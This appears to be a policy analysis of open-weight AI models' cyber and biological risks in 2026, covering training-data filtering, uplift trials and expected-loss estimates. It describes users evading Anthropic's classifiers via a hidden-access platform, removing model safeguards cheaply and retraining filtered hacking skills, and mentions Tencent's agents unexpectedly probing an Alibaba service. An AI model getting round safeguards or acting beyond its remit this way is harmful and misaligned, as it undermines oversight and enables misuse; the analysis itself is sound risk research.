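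Moonshot also tested a similar version without these measures to measure their effect. On its internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and the filtered one scored 81.0. If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The filtered model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still outscored its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody had independently verified these figures, but they suggest that an attacker who already had Kimi K3 would gain something by switching to the weakened model.

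It is also unclear whether the "absolute frontier" in Moonshot's standard includes closed models such as Mythos 5. If it does, a company could meet the standard while publishing the weights of a model far better at hacking than any that people can already download. The marginal risk of an open release depends much more on how the model compares with GLM-5.3 and other models whose weights are already public. If Moonshot meant the frontier among open-weight models, its test doesn't establish whether Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the standard, because it compares the model only with Moonshot's own.

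The draft rule probably didn't cause this decision by itself. Moonshot had to choose its data before or during training, and it could hardly have trained a model of this size in about a week. Moonshot may have expected something like the draft, since officials had consulted the industry while writing it. But weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have exempted it from the rule for large models, because its parameter count alone put it over the threshold.

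Revenue is an even weaker explanation. Filtering made the model worse at work that security companies would pay for, and publishing the weights lets other firms sell access to it. Cyber risk is the best explanation, although that may include the risk to Moonshot itself. The US government had considered sanctions on Chinese developers in July, after the release of Kimi K3, and a major attack using a Moonshot model would have given supporters of sanctions a much stronger argument.

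### Tencent leaves attack methods out of Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 through its own products on 4 November and said it would release the weights and a report on its safety tests later. It had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses.

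This resembles the distinction in the draft catalogue, where finding a vulnerability requires a licence and attacking with malicious code is banned. The two categories overlap somewhat. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so Hy4's defensive training could help with the first stage of an attack. Security teams also routinely test their own systems for weaknesses, so some of the material Tencent left out would have been useful to them.

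Tencent said its tests had found that Hy4 couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier to carry out. According to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, the company thought the model knew a lot of biology but was worse than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. Its own specialists also found no sign of higher cyber risk. These are Tencent's conclusions about its own product. The company removed material from the training data because of cyber risks, but for biology it relied at least partly on the model's remaining weaknesses.

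Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also put cyber before biology at an event in Hong Kong that month. Ding and Anderson report that he said "the cyber ability of models, and soon the bio ability" would become good enough to do harm. In 2025, OpenAI had ranked biology ahead of cyber for its own models.

The draft's threshold of 2 trillion parameters doesn't explain Tencent's choice, because Hy4 belongs to a family of models with 770 billion parameters, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*. But Tencent had an obvious reputational reason to advertise a model that is bad at hacking, because it had just had to explain the behaviour of its AI agents. In October, it disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unexpectedly online, and researchers said agents linked to Tencent's cloud had sought information from an Alibaba map service. Tencent found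 no evidence that anyone had intended this.

### Alibaba keeps its flagship closed

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so the draft would have required a licence to publish its weights but not to sell access to it. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that customers could use it only through Alibaba's services, and that the company promised smaller open-weight models without giving a date. Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions upgraded security measures and connects them with concern about cyberattacks that use open-weight models.

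Alibaba had started keeping its best models closed more than a year before it closed this one, so cyber risk and the new rule may not explain the decision. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* reported in September 2025 that Qwen3-Max was not open-source. According to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), Alibaba had also kept each later frontier release closed as of April 2026. Jordamøn attributes this to money. Alibaba wanted $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and it could use free smaller models to attract developers who would then pay for computing or for the best model.

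Revenue is therefore enough to explain why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max. The company already wanted to do so before the draft rules added another reason, and cyber risk was a respectable reason to give.

Revenue doesn't explain everything Alibaba did. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*, the company also filtered its training data to remove offensive cyber capabilities while keeping defensive ones, and added datasets and later training to limit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A closed model's developer can screen requests, so it has less need to remove a skill. Alibaba may have wanted a second layer of protection, or may have planned to use the same filtered data for the smaller models it will offer for download.

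Those smaller models matter more to the argument about open weights than Qwen4-Max does. Withholding a flagship model reduces the danger only if the models the company does publish are much worse at hacking. Size is a poor predictor of hacking ability, since even GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, had built a working exploit for Anthropic's researchers.

### Filtering out biological knowledge

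Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all relied on data filtering, removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Filtering appeals to open-weight developers because it is harder to undo than refusal training. An attacker can train away a model's refusals with a few examples, but to add the missing knowledge, the attacker has to find the hazardous material and train the model on it.

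The clearest evidence that this can work comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag training documents that might teach a model about biological threats, and a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. Then, to simulate an attack, they fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats.

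The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, which suggests that a developer could remove this knowledge without making the product worse.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from models, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens from the training data did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep than filtering whole documents. The method worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

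OpenAI's disappointing result from halving the biology data for gpt-oss doesn't contradict these findings. Half the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the dangerous material.

Filtering has a serious weakness even in biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or gave the model a search tool. An attacker would have to find sources that contain the missing details, which should stop some novices but probably not a trained biologist. The team's models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its tests used proxy questions because nobody can responsibly test knowledge of weapons directly.

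### Why offensive security is harder to remove

A developer can leave papers on enhancing viruses out of the training data and still train a good programming assistant. Offensive security overlaps much more with ordinary programming. To exploit a memory flaw, a model has to read code, predict what the program will do with strange input, write a small program, run it, and work out why it failed. Fixing an ordinary bug involves most of the same steps.

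Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, and OpenAI had attributed gpt-oss's failures to its trouble with long tasks. Filtering out hacking manuals would not stop developers from improving those general abilities.

Hacking material is also hard to separate from ordinary programming material in the training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that cyber content and vulnerability research had ended up in Moonshot's reinforcement-learning tasks and mid-training data. Developers use mid-training data after the initial training on raw text and before the later practice on tasks. Public code repositories contain patches, bug reports and tests that make a program crash. Removing all of this material would make the model worse at programming, but it also teaches the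 model many of the things an attacker needs to know.

Moonshot's scores are consistent with this. Removing cyber material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but the model's other improvements raised it by more than that. If this pattern continues, filtering will make each open-weight model somewhat less dangerous than it could have been, but the best available model will still get more dangerous each year. That would give defenders more time but would not solve the problem. How much more time is uncertain, because a score on one company's private test can't be converted into months.

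An attacker can also restore a model's hacking skills more easily than its skills at making pathogens. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A computer can check whether an exploit works, often within seconds, and can repeat the check thousands of times. Testing a new virus protocol requires laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and likely to attract attention. In 2026, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench through training that included the kind of practice Moonshot removed. A criminal gang would struggle to copy that training, but a state intelligence service might be able to do it with a model that someone else had filtered.

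Filtering training data also makes a model less useful to defenders. When Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July, it needed a model that understood real attack commands. A model that had never seen such commands would not refuse to analyze them, but it would be of little help. Closed developers can give a more capable version to verified security teams, but a developer that publishes one set of weights gives everyone the same version.

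Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. That seems fair for cyber, where filtering takes little effort and makes attacks somewhat harder. A filtered release is therefore preferable to an unfiltered one, but filtering is not a good reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous unless outsiders have tried to retrain the missing skill and failed.

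### Washington's different complaint

In November, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and had received classified briefings.

Four of the report's five headline findings concern adoption and competition: American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, low prices and good performance drive this use, much of China's progress comes from distillation (training on the outputs of American models), and Beijing spreads open weights to make other countries dependent. The other finding is that the risks grow as the models become more capable, and that ordinary tests may miss how differently they behave. None of the five mentions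 cyberattacks or biological weapons by name.

The foreword's main comparison is with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Small American carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The committees fear that companies will become just as dependent on Chinese models, which are harder to trace because anyone can rename or adapt them. This argument is about risks to a model's users, while the cyber argument against open weights is about the victims of attacks made with a model, who may never have used a Chinese model themselves.

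The committees also make the cyber argument. They cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and say the government can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They point to a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say anyone can strip a published model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. Judging by the table of contents, the longest group of recommendations concerns sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, so cyber may have affected the proposed remedies more than one would expect from the headline findings.

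Another recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative". This is a sensible answer to dependence, and American open-weight models already exist, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. But it doesn't address the cyber argument, because if an American company published a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, the attackers who broke into the South Korean banks could download that instead. A committee worried mainly about cyberattacks would have to ask how capable American open-weight models should be allowed to become.

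CNAS (2026) had made a similarly mixed case against Chinese models in August. It objected that the models comply with requests for help with hacking and online scams, and it also complained about smuggled chips, distillation, military use and harm to American open-source developers. These complaints can all be true, but they call for different policies. For example, stopping chip smuggling might slow the next Chinese model, but it would not affect the ones people have already downloaded.

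The Trump administration was meanwhile considering a rule that would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported in a story carried by Hindustan Times that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The rule was meant to discourage companies from relying on Chinese AI without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

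According to Reuters, the wider push against Chinese models reflects concerns that American companies will become dependent on them and that Chinese developers built them by copying American ones. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, so dependence is a reasonable worry. Disclosure might also help a company's customers or the government find where a faulty model is running. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, called disclosure an important step in managing the risks.

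A disclosure duty, however, would do almost nothing to counter cyber offense. The public would learn that Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers' questions, which Airbnb says it does through approved American providers. The duty would not make the weights harder to download, slow an attack or fix a vulnerability, and people who use an open-weight model to break into banks would not disclose it.

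## What biological and cyber evidence can each decide

Most of the new evidence about open-weight models in 2026 concerned hacking, but the evidence about biology changed too. In February, researchers published the largest trial yet of whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work needed to make a virus, and found little sign that it did. By the summer, Anthropic had become much less sure that its models couldn't help experts develop new weapons. The two findings are compatible because they concern different users and models about a year apart.

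### A trial with 153 novices

In 2025 AISI found that AI made novices much better at writing a plan for recovering a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could also do the laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned half of the participants to use only the internet, and let the other half also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

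The five tasks together imitated reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them all (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

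With only nine successes, the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled people's chances or cut them by three quarters. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it.

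The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helped at all. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

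Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices would have had trouble noticing. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the three tasks. Both predictions were far too high. But they implied that the AI group's completion rate would be 2.25 times the internet group's, and that ratio is within the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters may therefore have correctly estimated how much AI helps while underestimating how hard the tasks are.

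The trial is a reasonable guide to the open-weight models of August 2025. Its participants could use OpenAI's o3, which the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss had roughly matched in biology, and the developers' safety classifiers were off. It is a poor guide to the open-weight models available a year later. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. But they had only eight weeks of half-days, while someone determined to make a weapon could keep trying for years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

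### How close Anthropic thinks its models are

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

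In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model, although it found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed that threshold. It decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It considered the risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons low, but higher than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusions on both thresholds.

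The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a planning exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every team that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

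When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell specialist teams from generalist ones. Both exercises suggest that the model makes up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge. They can't show how much, because no team worked without the model, and five or six teams are too few to measure a small difference.

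Anthropic also ran newer uplift trials than the one in Boston, but only on paper. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic concedes that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether its model's biological designs would work. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because Hong and colleagues had shown how far a good plan can be from a finished virus.

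Automated tests don't fill this gap. One asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic intends to drop the test because its scoring can reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, notes that Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on weaknesses that people noticed while testing the model, such as poor strategic judgement. Different panels may judge the same model differently, which makes it hard to measure a capability lag in biology as AISI did for cyber.

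The two thresholds are Anthropic's own and do not bind other developers, but they show why biology is a difficult problem for open-weight models. The protections Anthropic requires for a CB-1 model include classifiers that block requests as they arrive, access controls, and security against theft of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up all three. An open-weight model with the same biological skills would therefore fail Anthropic's standard, even if Anthropic considered the closed version an acceptable risk.

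Evidence about the biological capabilities of the 2026 open-weight models is harder to interpret. Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, said it had got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce information about biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This demonstrated only that the model would answer. To estimate marginal risk, somebody would have to check whether the answers were correct and whether they helped people more than a web search would.

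### Scientists who hid their use of Claude

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The company says that, to its knowledge, no private firm had published such evidence before. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm.

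The first case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. The request had come from a platform that provided hidden access to Anthropic's models for researchers in countries the company doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and soon began using more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

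In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks the two models provided limited help, mostly with clerical work, data analysis and study design.

The other three cases mostly got past the classifiers. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The application focused on weakening a virus, and the classifiers didn't block it. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which the classifiers allow because this work can also lead to new painkillers.

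These people already had laboratories and training, unlike the untrained individual whom critics of open weights worried about in 2023. A model therefore probably adds less to what they can do, but they are much better placed to act on its advice. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude. They are better evidence that researchers at state-linked institutions want American models for sensitive work and will hide their identities to get them.

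The operator's response to the ban shows a limit of closed models, since users whom one developer refuses can move to another.

### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Observable incidents | Many attempted attacks and some confirmed break-ins | Worrying research, but no known attack in Anthropic's cases |
| Proxies for harm | Working exploits and simulated attacks | Knowledge tests, written plans and work with harmless viruses |
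| Severity | Usually moderate, occasionally very high | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Speed of repair | Hours to months, and never for some equipment | Months at best, and probably years |
| Would a false alarm come to light? | Often, if the forecast has a date | Rarely |
| Would a missed danger come to light? | Usually, though spying can stay hidden | Perhaps only after an outbreak, and not always then |

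Reported cyber incidents far outnumber biological ones. For one study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its September report also describes how a group it links to Russian intelligence took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and how suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole over a terabyte of data from a technology company. None of the five biological cases includes a comparable loss. That may mean that biological attacks with AI are much rarer, or that Anthropic can recognise a theft more easily than a weapons programme.

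Publishing the weights would make this difference larger. Even when attackers run a model privately, the companies they break into can find traces of the attack. Someone planning a biological attack with a downloaded model might leave no victims or traces until they released the pathogen. A lack of reported biological misuse is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for open-weight models than for closed ones.

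Cyber research also has better proxies for harm. Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3 against real versions of Firefox without hurting anyone. Biology researchers have to use a harmless virus, as Hong and colleagues did, and assume the result applies to a dangerous one.

A biological danger might stay hidden even after an attack. Anthropic points out that chikungunya circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak. When investigators can tell an outbreak was deliberate, they still may never learn whether AI helped.

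Researchers can test whether a model helps people complete the steps towards a biological weapon, though not how often somebody will want to take those steps. The trial in Boston, for example, could have shown a large effect of AI, and specialists had expected one.

### What a lag of four to seven months buys

AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. How much that time helps defenders depends on how quickly they repair their systems and how many systems attackers can hit.

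Suppose that 10,000 organisations run software with flaws that a new model can find. If its developer published the weights at once, attackers could break into 2,000 of them before defenders stopped the campaign. All these numbers are illustrative. If the developer keeps the model closed while organisations install fixes, the number of break-ins doesn't fall straight away, because attackers who can manage only 2,000 will still find 2,000 unrepaired targets. With *N* exposed organisations and enough capacity for *K* break-ins, the share that must be repaired before the number of victims starts to fall is

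1 − *K*/*N*

which here is 80 per cent.

If half of the organisations that still lack the fixes install them every *h* months, the share that has installed them after *t* months is 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

| Time to repair half of what remains (illustrative) | Repaired after 4 months | Repaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 99% |
| 2 months | 75% | 91% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% |

Both lags are long enough for repairs to pass 80 per cent in the first row of the table, and neither is long enough in the last. In the middle row, the answer depends on which end of AISI's range is right. After four months, 2,500 organisations are still exposed, so attackers can find their 2,000 victims as before. After seven months, only about 880 are exposed, and the delay has prevented at least 1,100 break-ins. To reach 80 per cent within four months, half of the organisations still exposed would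 have to complete repairs about every seven weeks.

The result also depends on the attackers' capacity. If automation lets them attack every exposed organisation, each repair prevents a break-in and the threshold disappears. A four-month delay in the middle row would then prevent 7,500 of 10,000 break-ins. VAPOR PANDA's campaign suggests that capacity is growing, which makes even a partial repair more valuable.

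The formula for repairs is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that fixes are available from the start and that the last systems are as easy to fix as the first. But defenders may get more time than the measured lag, and delaying an attack has some value even if it doesn't reduce the number of victims.

The same lag may help defenders much less in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described defence against a weaponised virus as a task of several years. If it took three years, to use an illustrative figure, and open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in biology too, which the government institutes haven't measured, the delay would cover only 11 to 19 per cent of that time. A vaccine programme that is 19 per cent complete may protect nobody, whereas repairing 19 per cent of computers protects their owners. Even if the programme took one year, it would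 be unfinished after seven months.

A short delay might still help a little, because an attacker also needs time. If it took someone two years to turn a model's help into a usable pathogen, people would be unprotected for one year without the delay and for five to eight months with it. This assumes defenders know which pathogen to prepare for. If the pathogen is new, nobody can start on a vaccine for it until the outbreak, so a delay would help only with general preparations such as better detection and protective equipment.

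A pause of a few months before publishing weights therefore helps mainly with cyber risk. A developer who thinks a model could seriously help someone start a pandemic has little reason to expect the danger to pass in that time. The choice is then closer to withholding the weights for years or deciding that the risk is small enough to accept.

### Many moderate losses or one enormous one

Restricting open weights because of biology means accepting a definite loss to avoid an uncertain and possibly tiny risk. A rough calculation of expected losses shows how much the comparison with cyber depends on that risk. Suppose that publishing a model leads to 1,000 more break-ins a year, costing $2 million each, for an expected cyber loss of $2 billion a year. Suppose also that a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and count each death as a loss of $1 million, for a total of $10 trillion. All these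 inputs are illustrative, and some people would object to pricing deaths at all.

With these numbers, the expected biological loss is larger than the cyber loss if the release raises the annual probability of a pandemic by more than 1 in 5,000. If the increase is 1 in 1,000, the expected biological loss is $10 billion a year, five times the cyber loss. If it is 1 in a million, the expected biological loss is $10 million a year. The estimated increase in probability might be wrong by a factor of 1,000, while the estimates of the cost of a break-in and the size of the pandemic, though debatable, are unlikely to be that far off.

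One can break the increase into parts:

Δ*p* ≈ *a* × *s* × (*R* − 1)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts each year by people who would use the model, *s* is each attempt's chance of success without it, and *R* is the factor by which the model multiplies that chance. The approximation works when the chances are small.

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a rough value for *R*, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task applies to a whole attack. The model then raises the chance of success by 42 in 100,000, or about 1 in 2,400, and the expected loss from that increase is $4.2 billion. The top of the trial's interval, 2.62, gives $16.2 billion. Any value below 1 would mean the model adds no risk, so a larger trial could change the answer.

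But if the chance of success without the model is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss at 1.42 falls from $4.2 billion to $42 million. Trials of a model's helpfulness can't determine that chance or how many people will try. Intelligence agencies and historians of terrorism can help estimate the number of attempts, and laboratory studies can help show which steps people without expertise fail at. Even with this evidence, the range of plausible estimates would still be wide.

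Expert forecasts are another possible source of evidence. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about both financial losses from cybercrime and the likelihood of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Having the same people consider both is useful, but while forecasts of cybercrime losses can be compared with later records, a forecast of a very rare catastrophe may never be tested. The forecasters' poor predictions for the Boston trial are also a reason for caution.

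GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* quantifies the risk in one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It argues that a quantitative model can reveal which premises experts disagree about, which is probably the best use of such a calculation. For example, two people who disagree about open weights may find that they agree about what an AI model can do but disagree about how many people would want to use it to start an epidemic.

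Cyber risk also includes rare attacks that could do enormous damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers one kind, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Better security has made these worms harder to build, and states carried out the recent major attacks. GovAI thinks many other groups would probably use worms if AI made them easy to build. It consulted a small group of experts in 2025, before Anthropic developed Mythos Preview, so any estimates from the survey may already be too low. A count of ordinary break-ins is little help in assessing this danger, for much the same reason that it is little help in assessing the danger of pandemics.

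### Should incident data decide?

The companies that signed the July letter wanted restrictions to follow evidence of actual harm, and Nathan Lambert judged the warnings about open weights by whether that harm had appeared. Their position is strong in cyber because attacks are frequent enough to count, most are survivable, and developers can learn from one release before deciding on the next. Without such a test, repeated predictions of disaster could keep useful models from the public indefinitely.

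Incident data has a weakness even for cyber offense. If a release adds 1,000 break-ins to the usual 5,000, analysts should notice the increase within a year, but they would still have to work out whether the release caused it.

The opposing view is that a quiet record is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. With the earlier numbers, if a release adds a 1 in a million chance of a pandemic each year, the chance that it causes none in ten years is 99.999 per cent. If it adds 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 99 per cent. Ten quiet years would hardly help to show which number is right, although one implies an expected loss a thousand times as large as the other. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many of the risks of the most capable AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". A calculation like the one above also leaves out any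 disaster that nobody has thought of.

If the absence of a catastrophe never counts as evidence against the risk, this view can justify restricting every new model indefinitely. Its supporters need to name other evidence that would change their minds. A trial like the one in Boston, with newer models and several times as many people, could provide it. If novices with unrestricted models still failed as often as those using the internet, the case for withholding weights because of novices would be much weaker. If a model greatly helped novices work with a harmless virus, that would be a good reason to withhold it before anyone had been hurt.

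Explicit predictions may help too. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack that uses AI might happen. Writing them down beforehand prevents people from claiming afterwards that they knew all along. But the predictions can't settle how likely such an attack is, because they are hard to check until one happens.

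Incident data is a good guide to whether open-weight models at GLM-5.3's level are causing more ordinary cybercrime, and it should count for a lot in decisions about similar models. For pandemics and self-spreading worms, where incident data can't provide that guidance, developers have to rely on capability tests and judgements about how many people would attempt an attack, and accept that they may never find out whether they were too cautious.

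### Can cyber tell us anything about biology?

If a year passes after the release of GLM-5.3 without a disaster, there are at least three possible explanations, with different implications for biology.

One possibility is that tests exaggerate what models can do in practice, which would be somewhat reassuring about biology too. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it gave less weight to impressive test results partly because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It knew this effect best from software engineering but expected it in biology as well. The Boston trial supports this, since the models' strong scores on biology tests hadn't led to many finished viruses.

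A second explanation is that defenders repaired the most important flaws in time. That would be good news about Project Glasswing and similar efforts, but it wouldn't be reassuring about biology, where a few months of repair can't provide the same protection. A third is that attackers were slow to adopt the model or preferred other methods. Criminals who want money and spies who want documents have different motives from someone who wants to start a pandemic, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what that person would do.

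It is hard to tell from the calm alone which of these explanations is correct, and only the first supports much of a conclusion about biology. Even that conclusion is about how far to trust test scores, and it doesn't establish that the probability of an attack is negligible.

Serious cyber damage would be similarly hard to interpret. It would show that people were willing to use open-weight models for harm, could remove the safeguards, and shared the necessary tools, as they did with ARTEX. All of these matter in biology too. But most of the novices in Boston failed at physical work, which hackers don't have to do. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins would therefore be a good reason to restrict models that are good at hacking, but only weak evidence that an amateur could assemble a virus.

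A developer deciding whether to publish a model with strong biological skills would therefore learn more from repeating the Boston trial with that model than from a year of cyber incident reports, whatever they showed.
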